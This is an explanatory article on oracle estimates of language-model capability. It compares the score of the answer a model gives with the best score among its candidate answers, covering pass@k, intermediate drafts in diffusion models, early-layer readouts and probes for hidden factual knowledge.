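# Oracle estimates of model capability: the answers a model can reach and the answers it gives

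## The answer a model gives and the best answer among its candidates

An oracle estimate of a language model's capability is the score the model would get if a judge with the answer key always picked the best of several candidate answers to each question. Researchers compare it with the ordinary benchmark score, which counts only the answer the model gives. The oracle estimate is usually higher, sometimes by tens of percentage points, and researchers disagree about what the difference measures. Speech recognition groups were using the same idea in the late 1980s, when they looked for the right sentence further down their systems' lists of candidates.

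*Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model reached the correct answer to a mathematics problem and then replaced it. The model was a diffusion language model, which drafts a whole response at once and revises it over a fixed number of steps, here 64. The correct answer, 25, was in the draft at step 55, but by step 64 the model had changed it to 2. The benchmark counts only the last step, so the question scores zero. A judge who could choose among all 64 drafts would score it as correct.

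A diffusion model's changes of answer are easy to see because every step produces a complete draft. Most language models write from left to right, but their answers also change along the way. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked the predicted answer along a model's written reasoning. On numeric questions, the answer changed about eight times on average, or about twice once short-lived changes were filtered out.

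### How a model writes an answer and how a grader extracts it

A left-to-right model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The program then uses a decoding rule to choose one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains the decoding rule with a line segment of length 1, cut into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. Sampling means throwing a dart at the segment and writing whichever token it hits. Greedy decoding takes the token with the longest piece. A setting called temperature resizes the pieces before the throw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. If three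 tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and a temperature of 2 to about 47, 33 and 19 percent. Many systems also delete the smallest pieces before the throw.

Greedy decoding gives the same text for the same prompt, at least in principle, but sampled texts quickly diverge. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.45 at each of ten successive steps, a sampled text matches the greedy one through all ten only about once in 2,900 tries. A single different token changes every probability after it, because the model conditions on what it has already written. One model therefore has many answers to the same question, and the decoding rule determines which one the user sees. Aboulalaâ notes that, as of 2026, chat systems normally use sampling, and the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set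 temperature to 1.0 by default. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) observed that most evaluations used a single output per example, and found that greedy decoding outperformed sampling on most of the benchmarks it covered.

The finished text then goes to a grader, often a short program that extracts one answer, for example the last number in the text or the number after an agreed marker, and compares it with the key. A correct number earlier in the text gets no credit. This is mostly appropriate, because a worked solution contains many numbers, and a grader that accepted a match with any of them would pass many wrong answers.

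The rule used to extract a model's answer can greatly change its score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) applied three rules to the same set of outputs from the open model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Taking the last number gave 90.37 percent, and taking the number after a marker gave 87.87 percent. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.59 percent because it often extracted intermediate arithmetic. The last-number rule can also fail. In a case from *vSkipper* (2026), a model wrote "Confidence: 95%" after the marked answer 594, and the rule extracted 95. *What Broke & Why* (2026), also by Verma, recommends accepting only an answer inside a designated box and marking everything else as unparseable, although this rejects some right answers in the wrong format.

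For an oracle estimate, the grader applies the rule to every candidate. If the rule accepts a number from anywhere in the text, each candidate is another chance to find a 25 by accident.

### The two scores and the gap

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, give definitions precise enough to compute with. For question i, let d(i) be 1 if the answer the model gives under its normal procedure is correct, and 0 if it is wrong. Some search method also produces K candidate answers to the same question. Let o(i) be the maximum correctness among them: 1 if at least one candidate is correct, 0 if none is. Over n questions,

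D = (1/n) × the sum of all d(i)

O_K = (1/n) × the sum of all o(i)

D is the output score and O_K the oracle score. The oracle gap is O_K − D.

Suppose a model produces four candidate answers to each of ten questions and gives one of the four as its output. The output is right on five questions. On three others, the output is wrong but another candidate is right, and on the last two, all four candidates are wrong. The output score is 50 percent, the oracle score is 80 percent and the gap is 30 points. Of the eight questions with a right candidate, the model answers five correctly, a conversion rate of 62.5 percent. A much weaker model with an output score of 10 percent and an oracle score of 40 percent has the same gap, so reports of the gap should include both scores.

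In the example, the gap can't be negative because the candidate pool includes the model's actual output. If the output comes from greedy decoding and the candidates come only from sampling, the model can answer a question correctly even when every sampled candidate is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore ask that the output and the candidates be compared on the same questions, with the same answer format and grading rule.

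In their own measurements, the gap varied widely between models. They drew eight samples per question at temperature 0.8, using 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

| Model | Benchmark | Output score (%) | Oracle score, K = 8 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 13.3 | 44.7 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 12.7 | 40.0 | 27.3 |
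| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 22.7 | 32.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | 32.7 | 35.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 84.0 | 92.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 90.7 | 96.0 | 5.3 |

The gaps in the table are measured from the output score, while Li and colleagues report the distance from a majority vote over the eight samples, which is slightly different. With 150 questions, the 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-14B amount to four questions. The GSM8K output scores are also very low, very likely in part because of the test conditions. On the same benchmark, Verma measured 93.18 percent for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, when it could write up to 1,024 tokens, and 0.08 percent when the program cut it off after eight. Both scores in a pair like this depend on the test conditions as well as the model.

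### What the oracle may choose from

Candidates most often come from repeated sampling. The researcher asks the model the same question K times, and the oracle chooses among the finished answers, any of which a user might have received.

Candidates can also come from the steps of a single generation, as with the lost 25. Here the oracle in effect chooses when to stop, and its score, called the ever-pass rate, is the share of questions on which at least one step is correct. These candidates resemble one another more than separate samples do, since each draft revises the one before. They exist only where the procedure leaves intermediate answers, and *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that a model revising a complete program in place leaves none.

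Researchers can also get candidate answers from inside the network. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and researchers can try to read an answer from an early layer, or change which layers run and let the altered network generate one. Li and colleagues changed which layers run and left the weights untouched. With such candidates, the oracle chooses among variants of the network that nobody uses in practice, so a success is weaker evidence of what a user could have got.

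In internal scoring of given answers, the researcher supplies the options, as in a multiple-choice test, and computes the probability the model assigns to each one. No search is needed because the right answer is always among the options, so the model can get oracle credit only for ranking it first. Li and colleagues call this recognition and exclude it from their oracle score, arguing that ranking an answer first is no evidence that the model would ever write it.

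Finally, a researcher can supply the start of a response, such as the first lines of a solution, and let the model finish it. The oracle then chooses among openings as well as continuations. If the person who wrote the openings knew the answer, part of the solution may have come from that person rather than the model.

Li and colleagues call a question reachable only relative to a protocol, which fixes the question set, answer format, grading rule, temperature, search method and number of candidates. If the search does not find an answer, the model may still be able to produce it. For example, if a model gets a question right in 1 percent of samples, eight samples will all miss the right answer 92 percent of the time, and 200 samples will all miss it 13 percent of the time.

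The formula that produces token probabilities never gives exactly zero, as Aboulalaâ explains, so a model sampled without cutting off improbable tokens has some chance of writing any answer that fits within the length limit. With unlimited tries, it can reach every such answer, including nonsense. An oracle score is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with the number of tries, K, and the temperature.

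### Missing candidates and badly ranked ones

In the ten-question example, the model failed on questions 6 to 10, but only questions 6 to 8 had a correct answer among its candidates. A better way of choosing among them can fix those three failures but not the other two. Engineers in other fields separated these two kinds of failure for this reason long before anyone applied the idea to chatbots.

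*The N-Best Algorithm* (Chow and Schwartz, 1989) describes a speech recogniser that produced a ranked list of its N most likely sentences, where others gave only the top one. A slower program with more knowledge of language could then work through the list. For the spoken command "Set chart switch resolution to high", the system's first choice was "Set charts which resolution to five", and the correct sentence came fifth. The scheme only works if the correct sentence is on the list. Without a grammar to guide the recogniser, about 20 percent of the correct sentences were missing. With a fairly weak statistical grammar, 99 percent of 215 test sentences had the correct version among the top 24.

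Two years later Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues, in *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses*, worked with a recogniser that had the correct sentence in its top 20 in 98 percent of cases but ranked it first in only 71 percent. Most of its errors therefore came from ranking, not from missing candidates. Rescoring the lists with a second recogniser and combining the scores raised the 71 percent to 79, which still left most of the gap.

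Machine translation researchers adopted the method and found that it could overstate gains in quality. In 2004, Och, Gildea and colleagues estimated in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* how much a perfect reranker could gain from their Chinese–English system's lists. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap in wording with human reference translations. The system's first choices scored 31.6, and an oracle choosing from 1,024 candidates per sentence scored 45.3. But the oracle had chosen its translations to match the same references used to score them. Och and colleagues therefore also had it choose using one reference and scored its choices against three others. Against three references, the system's first choices scored 28.3. An oracle that chose using the scoring references reached 40.0, higher than the 35.8 for human translations,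 while one that chose using a different reference reached 31.7. The gain fell from 11.7 points to 3.4, because most of it had come from matching the wording of particular references.

In *Assessing Phrase-Based Translation Models with Oracle Decoding*, Wisniewski, Allauzen and Yvon (2010) named the possible failures. An induction error means that the system's rules cannot build the reference translation. A model error means that the translation the system scores highest is not the best one. A search error means that the program fails to find the translation it would score highest. Wisniewski and colleagues used the reference to find the best translation that a system's phrase table could produce. They concluded that the tables could already yield very high BLEU scores and that the scoring function was the main bottleneck. Och and colleagues' earlier findings call for some caution here, because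 the reference guided this search too.

In *Correct but Unselectable*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for language models between a coverage failure, where no candidate in the pool is correct, and a conversion failure, where the selector does not pick a correct candidate. On one multiple-choice question with the correct answer J, their system had eight candidates: three contained no readable answer, three gave A, one gave J and one gave F. A majority vote picks A, but the oracle score counts the question as a success because one candidate gave J, even if that candidate was a lucky guess.

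### Pass@k

The most familiar oracle score today comes from programming. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex models and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. They scored the models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests, averaged over problems. They credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and describe it as the result of an oracle picking the best of k samples with prior knowledge of the tests.

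One could estimate pass@k by drawing k samples per problem and checking whether any of them passes, but the result jumps around a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n instead (200 in their case), count the number c that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. With n = 10 samples of which c = 2 are correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them consist entirely of wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

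Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 by putting the observed success rate of 2 in 10 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, which gives about 0.67, is biased. If the true success rate is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672, but the number of correct answers, c, varies from one set of ten samples to another. Over all possible sets, the formula with the binomials averages exactly 0.672, whereas this shortcut averages 0.594, because a low c reduces its estimate more than an equally high c raises it.

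Pass@1 is the chance that one random sample is correct, so it equals the output score only if the model normally answers with one sample drawn at the same settings. The best temperature also depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs and pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct. A researcher who tunes the temperature separately for each score is comparing two configurations of the model.

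Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7 percent of the HumanEval problems with one sample. With 100 samples and the unit tests to pick among them, it solved 77.5 percent. Programmers sometimes have tests to run and can then reach much of that higher score. Users of an autocomplete tool have no tests, so Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. With this rule, Codex-S solved 44.5 percent, which recovers about 7 of the 40 points between the two scores.

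The remaining points in the gap have three possible interpretations. The first is that the model can solve these problems, but its normal way of answering doesn't make use of that ability. The second is that the gap comes largely from using the answer key to select correct attempts, since enough varied attempts will include some correct ones even when the model has little ability. Measuring what guessing alone would score can test this. The third is that picking out the right answer is part of being able to solve a problem, which would make the output score the better measure of ability.

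## Scoring the intermediate steps of a single generation

Pass@k takes its candidates from separate attempts, whereas the drafts of a diffusion language model provide many candidates within a single attempt.

### How a diffusion language model writes

A diffusion language model starts from the prompt followed by a fixed number of blank positions, each holding a mask token. At every step, the network reads the whole sequence and predicts a token for every blank at once, with a probability for each. The decoding program keeps the most probable predictions and masks the rest again. The cycle repeats, with the kept tokens as context, until no blanks are left.

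Wang and colleagues ran LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, with half as many steps as positions. A 128-token response therefore took 64 steps, and the program kept two tokens at each step. They also split the response into blocks and filled them from left to right, so the program kept tokens only in the current block.

The network fills every blank at every step, so even the first step gives a complete draft, which a grader can read like the final text. *MetaState* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows 16 tokens from one such run, part of the solution to a word problem. The first draft, made when all 16 positions were blank, ended "for her her her". The fifth ended "for her friends", which matched the reference solution, although the program had kept only four of the 16 tokens by then.

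Tokens that the program has kept stay fixed for the rest of the run. The others are provisional, and the network does not receive them as input at the next step. In the case of the lost 25, the program had kept about 110 of the 128 tokens by step 55, when the draft gave that answer. Since the answer still changed afterwards, at least part of it was very likely in one of the 18 or so open positions. The program masked those positions again, the network made new predictions for them from the surrounding text, and the final draft gave 2. The network never compared 25 with 2, although the change looks as if the model reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it.

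Xia and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to how little information passes from one step to the next. Each step produces long vectors inside the network that hold much more information than the chosen tokens, but the program discards them. The next step has to work everything out again from a partly masked text.

### The ever-pass rate

For question i, let e(i, k) be 1 if the draft at step k is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Over n questions, the ever-pass rate up to step t is

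EverPass(t) = (1/n) × the sum over i of max{e(i, 1), ..., e(i, t)}

The rate cannot fall as t grows. At the last step, it exceeds the output score by the share of questions on which some earlier draft was right and the final one was wrong.

Wang and colleagues measured both scores for LLaDA-8B-Instruct and a later version, LLaDA-1.5, on four mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500 (500 competition problems), SVAMP (elementary word problems) and Countdown (a puzzle in which the player combines three given numbers to reach a target). On GSM8K with 128-token responses, LLaDA-8B-Instruct had an output score of 68.5 percent and an ever-pass rate of 80.5 percent, so on about one question in eight it drafted the correct answer but ended with a wrong one.

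About 39 percent of the drafts on SVAMP and about 4 percent on MATH500 were already correct at the first step, before the program had kept any tokens of working. Accuracy on SVAMP fell between steps 3 and 20 and then recovered.

Xia and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 on a subset of GSM8K, using LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 256 steps. The output score was 63 percent and the ever-pass rate 79 percent, a gap of 16 points. They then added a small trained memory that carries information from each step to the next, leaving the original network unchanged. The output score rose to 66 percent while the ever-pass rate stayed at 79, as one would expect if some correct drafts are lost for lack of memory. But the memory closed only 3 of the 16 points, and in their main GSM8K test it added just one point.

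### Letting the drafts vote

Wang and colleagues also tried an answer-blind selector, which works without the answer key. It takes a weighted vote among all the drafts of one run. The program extracts the answer from each draft, adds up the weights of the drafts that agree, and returns the answer with the largest total. The drafts already exist, so the vote adds almost no computation.

When every draft counted equally, the vote lowered LLaDA-8B-Instruct's score by an average of 0.8 points, because the early drafts are often poor. Wang and colleagues got the best results with weights that grow exponentially, so that the last of 64 drafts counts about 137 times as much as the first. This weighting strongly favours the final output, which the vote is supposed to correct. If the model had answered 25 in every draft up to step 55 and 2 in the last nine, those nine drafts would carry about 51 percent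 of the total weight, and the vote would still return 2.

The table gives the results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct at the shortest and longest of the three response lengths that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Benchmark | Response length (tokens) | Output score (%) | Ever-pass rate (%) | Gap (points) | Gain from the vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | 68.5 | 80.5 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 512 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
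| MATH500 | 128 | 27.4 | 40.2 | 12.8 | 1.0 |
| MATH500 | 512 | 35.8 | 47.2 | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| SVAMP | 128 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| SVAMP | 512 | 84.7 | 86.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Countdown | 128 | 20.3 | 28.1 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Countdown | 512 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Over all four benchmarks and three lengths, the gap averages 7.8 points and the vote gains 1.5, or about a fifth of the gap. That fraction may be slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues chose the steepness of the weights that gave the highest average gain. For LLaDA-1.5, the average gap is 7.9 points and the average gain is 1.2. On Sudoku, where fewer than 5 percent of all drafts were correct, the vote lowered the score from 5.5 to 2.8 percent at the longest length.

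An independent test found smaller gains. *Prefix-Denoising Consistency* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tested the same vote on three diffusion models and five benchmarks, letting the models fill in any part of the response at any step instead of working block by block. At each model's best-scoring response length, the vote changed the score by −0.2 to +0.3 points. With blocks of 32 tokens, closer to Wang and colleagues' procedure, it added about 1.4 points for LLaDA-8B on GSM8K at lengths 128 and 256, similar to the original result. On MATH-500, it left the score unchanged or lowered it slightly.

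The two ways of decoding can also give very different output scores. With 512-token responses, LLaDA-8B scored 81.8 percent on GSM8K when decoding in blocks and 18.9 percent when decoding with the whole response open. A report of an ever-pass rate should therefore describe the decoding schedule, just as a report of pass@k should give the temperature.

Ichihara and colleagues had more success with a method that generates new text. It keeps the first 10, 50 or 90 percent of a finished response, masks the rest, has the model fill it in again, and takes a majority vote among the three new answers. With the whole response open, this raised LLaDA-8B's GSM8K score at length 256 from 60.7 to 65.9 percent, compared with a gain of 0.1 points from the vote among drafts. The method relies on correct answers being easier to reproduce. When it kept half of the response, the model gave a correct answer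 again 95 percent of the time, but repeated the same wrong answer only 28 percent of the time. The procedure takes up to about two and a half times as many steps as a single run when the first response fills the window. Its gains come from new candidates, so they are not evidence that a selector could have found the right answer among the first run's drafts.

### Training a model to keep its answer

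Wang and colleagues also measured how much an answer moves about during a run. Their measure, temporal semantic entropy, groups the drafts by the meaning of their answers and computes

TSE = − the sum over groups C of p(C) × log p(C)

where p(C) is the weight of the drafts in group C. If all drafts give the same answer, TSE is zero. If each of 64 equally weighted drafts gives a different one, it is log 64, or about 4.16. With 48 drafts giving 25 and 16 giving 2, it is about 0.56. Questions that the model finally got right generally had lower values than those it got wrong.

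This suggested a training signal that needs no answer key. Wang and colleagues had the model write a group of responses to each question, scored each response by its negative TSE, and trained the model to make those that scored above average more likely. They left out the first half of each run, where the answers are rough. They compared this with training that rewards correct final answers, and with a combination of the two rewards. The table shows the gain for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, averaged over three response lengths, starting from a version that had already received some supervised training on worked solutions.

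| Benchmark | Reward for stability (points) | Reward for correctness (points) | Both rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| MATH500 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| SVAMP | 4.8 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Countdown | 24.7 | 15.1 | 25.3 |

The gains on Countdown are very large for a reward that doesn't depend on whether answers are correct, but most of them can't come from saving correct drafts. Before training, LLaDA-1.5 had an output score of 21.1 percent on Countdown at length 256 and an ever-pass rate of 27.0 percent, so keeping every correct draft would have added 5.9 points. Training on stability alone raised the output score to 55.9 percent, so the model must have learned to reach answers that had not appeared in any draft of its earlier run. The trained models also wrote shorter responses, which Wang and colleagues suspect may reduce the changes of answer. After training, the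 ever-pass rate was still higher than the output score.

The numbers in the table are probably somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues tested each model every 100 training steps from step 600 to step 8,000 and reported the best result from as many as 75 versions of the model. Choosing the best version this way also uses the answer key. They took this practice from the earlier work on rewarding correctness, so it probably affects all three columns and distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts the individual numbers.

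A reward for stability can also reinforce a stable wrong answer. On Sudoku, this reward alone raised the score from 12.2 to 15.2 percent at the shortest length but lowered it from 5.5 to 3.3 percent at the longest. Adding it to the correctness reward improved the Sudoku score at every length, perhaps because it gives the model finer feedback than a simple right or wrong.

### Answers that settle halfway

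Other researchers have used the drafts to save time when answers settle early, rather than change late as in *Time Is a Feature*. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that up to 99 percent of instances could be decoded correctly with half of the usual steps. Its stopping rule, Prophet, measures the difference in probability between the two leading candidates for a token and fills in all the remaining tokens once the difference is large enough. On LLaDA-8B and another diffusion model, Dream-7B, Prophet cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 while maintaining quality.

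The two findings are compatible because most answers can settle by the halfway point while a minority keep changing, and the oracle gap comes entirely from that minority. Prophet roughly maintained quality and did not raise it by anything close to 12 points, which suggests that stopping early either recovers few of the correct answers that would otherwise be lost or loses about as many as it recovers.

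A selector would do better if it could tell when a settled prediction is correct. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) studied this for single words by masking 40 percent of the tokens in short Wikipedia passages and having LLaDA-8B-Base restore them in 32 steps. On average, most predictions stopped changing within about five steps. Predictions that were settled from the start were correct about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent for those that settled between steps 5 and 9 and about 49 percent for later ones, so accuracy did not fall steadily with later settling. At the end of the run, the model gave an average probability of 0.88 to correct tokens and 0.82 to wrong ones, a small difference, and the probabilities had become much less accurate as estimates of correctness over the run. Filling in missing words is a much easier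 task to define than solving a problem, so these figures may not apply to whole answers.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* offers an explanation for the weak signal. In standard training, the network gets feedback only on its predictions for masked positions, so it isn't trained to give a low probability to a wrong token that is already visible. To test this, Zhang and colleagues put a single wrong token into working programs and checked which token the model rated least probable. In three diffusion models, this was the wrong token only 9 to 18 percent of the time.

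The models then revised the programs by masking and predicting again every token with a probability of 0.9 or less. Dream-7B-Base had repaired 77.6 percent of the programs after one round, but only 73.2 percent passed their tests after four. The two other models improved with more rounds. This procedure can overwrite tokens that ordinary LLaDA decoding would have kept, so the result does not directly explain the lost 25. But it shows that a model can produce a correct text and then spoil it because its probabilities are a poor guide to which tokens are wrong.

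### Reading an answer from an early layer

Left-to-right models don't write full drafts along the way, although researchers can interrupt their reasoning and force an answer. But they compute each token layer by layer, and a model such as LLaMA-7B does this in 32 layers.

Each layer takes one vector per position in the text, the hidden state, and passes on a revised version. After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector h at the current position by the output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

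z = W × h

This gives a score for every token, which a standard formula turns into a probability. A researcher can also multiply W by the hidden state of an earlier layer and read off the most probable token. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 as the "logit lens". In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which first applies a trained linear correction to each layer's hidden state.

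W fits the hidden states of the last layer, so it may fail to turn an earlier layer's hidden state into the right token even when that state already holds the information needed for the answer. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *SimLens* on ARC, the science test. A small classifier trained on the hidden states could pick out the answer at much earlier layers than the logit lens could.

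SimLens passes hidden states from the chosen layer through the rest of the network before applying W, rather than reading them directly. It keeps the hidden states of only two tokens, the token that starts the text and the last token of the prompt, where the model would begin its answer. The remaining layers process these two as if they were the whole text. The method needs no training and adds little computation, but it only suits questions with a one-token answer, such as a letter or yes or no.

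With LLaMA-7B on ARC, SimLens rose above chance at layer 14 and matched the full model by layer 18, while the logit lens only started to improve at layer 21. Across two older 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, SimLens averaged 68.4 percent at its best layer, and a direct reading of the same layers averaged 25.2 percent. The gap was widest on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where SimLens scored 84.9 percent at layer 16 of LLaMA-7B and the direct reading scored 0. Random guessing between yes and no would score about half, so the direct reading must have given other words. All the models had received some additional training on the downstream data, so the figures don't describe them as released.

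On three newer models, the best-layer scores of SimLens and the logit lens differed by no more than 1.1 points, and the main advantage of SimLens was reaching good scores some layers earlier. SimLens also does more than read out the state at a layer. Before W produces the answer, the upper layers process an input they would never see in normal use, so some of the work may happen after the layer under study. A correct SimLens answer at layer 16 is therefore good evidence that the first 16 layers have gathered the information needed for the answer, but weaker evidence that the answer is already present at that layer.

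### Two meanings of "oracle"

Work on layers also uses "oracle" for something different from an oracle score. Engineers would like to save time by stopping the computation at an early layer whenever the later ones would not change the token. To find the most time this could save, they test an ideal rule that is given the final layer's output in advance. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this an oracle. Its rule stops at a layer if that layer's output is similar enough to the last layer's, which a real program could check only by running all the layers.

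This oracle's target is the model's own output, right or wrong, rather than the answer key. If full agreement with that output is required, the oracle's score equals the output score. The oracle is used to measure the share of layers that can be skipped. Wei and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by up to about 5 points and found that this share was small, and mostly smaller in newer models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the oracle could skip 4.7 percent of the layers in Llama2-7B, 0.2 percent in Llama3-8B and 0.1 percent in Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model was an exception at 7.3 percent.

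An oracle in the sense of the ever-pass rate would instead use the answer key to choose a layer for each question, and count the question as solved if any layer gave the right answer. Its score can be far above the output score, but it means very little on tests with few options. On a yes-or-no question, the model gets credit whenever the readout gives both answers at different layers. With four options and 32 layers that each guessed independently, at least one layer would be right on 99.99 percent of questions. In practice, neighbouring layers give similar answers, so the true figure for guessing would be lower, but a researcher would have to measure it before interpreting the score. The same problem arises when the candidate answers come from random paths through the layers or from silencing parts of a layer.

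Ma, Zheng and colleagues report the best single layer for a whole benchmark, which leaves much less room for luck. In five of six pairings of a newer model with a benchmark, SimLens at its best layer came within a point of the full model. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, which scored 63.0 percent at full depth, 72.1 percent with SimLens at layer 18 and 71.9 percent with the logit lens at layer 29. The gain of about 9 points was nearly the same with two different readouts, so it is unlikely to come from picking the luckiest of 32 layers. If the same layer also did better on new questions, a user could stop there every time and get the gain without an oracle.

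## The view that the model holds the answer and fails to bring it out

Many researchers describe cases like the lost 25, or Llama-3.1-8B's better BoolQ answers at layer 18, by saying that the model has the answer and fails to bring it out. If they are right, a large oracle gap is a sign of unused ability, and the remedy is a better way of getting answers out of the model, not a bigger model or more training data. The support for this view comes from an old distinction in linguistics and, more recently, from two large sets of measurements, both of factual recall.

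### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday." The speaker knows the right form, but something interfered with using it. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

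Psychologists distinguish a missing ability from a hidden one by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Experimenters therefore gave them a test that only required looking, and the babies stared longer at floating objects than at objects resting on a surface. The same method can also give evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

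Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. For example, an image classifier often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can usually give any answer, so the two may answer differently even if they can recognise the same things.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't assume a model has knowledge in the human sense. They complain that researchers question whether a good score reflects competence but rarely consider that a model may be competent despite a bad score.

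Millière and Rathkopf describe three things that can hide an answer the model holds. The first is an extra demand in the task. Hu and Frank tested models' grammar by asking which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and by comparing the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, probably because it didn't require the models to make explicit judgements about grammar. The second is too little computation. One experimental model, which can repeat its internal processing as often as the user likes, ranked the wrong word for a blank higher after a few rounds and the right one higher after more. The third is interference, as when a small network has learned a general method for addition but memorised answers still affect its output.

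People can disagree about what counts as "ideal conditions." A model given a plainer question or more computation must still find the answer itself. A judge who picks the right answer out of 1,000 attempts does part of the model's job, so the distinction between competence and performance does not by itself justify treating an oracle score as competence. For that, one would want evidence that something in the model separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

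### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for this evidence in factual questions. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well one can use the model to rank answers. Take a question q, a set A of correct answers (which may include several wordings) and a set W of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function S uses information from the model to rate each answer. The knowledge score is then

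K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

where a is a correct answer, w is a wrong one, and |A| and |W| are the sizes of the two sets. K is 1 if every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and random scores would give about 0.5.

K depends on the scoring function, so Gekhman and colleagues could compare functions on the same answers. An external function may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal function may also use the intermediate values computed to produce them. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal function gives a clearly higher average K than any external one.

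They tried three external functions. One is the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Another adjusts this for the answer's length. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model picks "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Their internal function was a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state h from one layer after the model has processed the question and a proposed answer, and computes

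S = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + b))

The weights v and b are trained on answers already marked right or wrong. In this case, the answers were to 2,000 questions that did not overlap with the test facts.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's scores for six answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
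|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the probability of writing each one, "Volvo" beats three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8, or 0.375. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and ties with the fourth, and "Volvo" beats two. Ties don't count, so K is 5/8. The probe gets all eight pairs right, so K is 1. But K measures only the order of the answers. The probe's highest score was only 0.465, so a cut-off of one half would have rejected all six.

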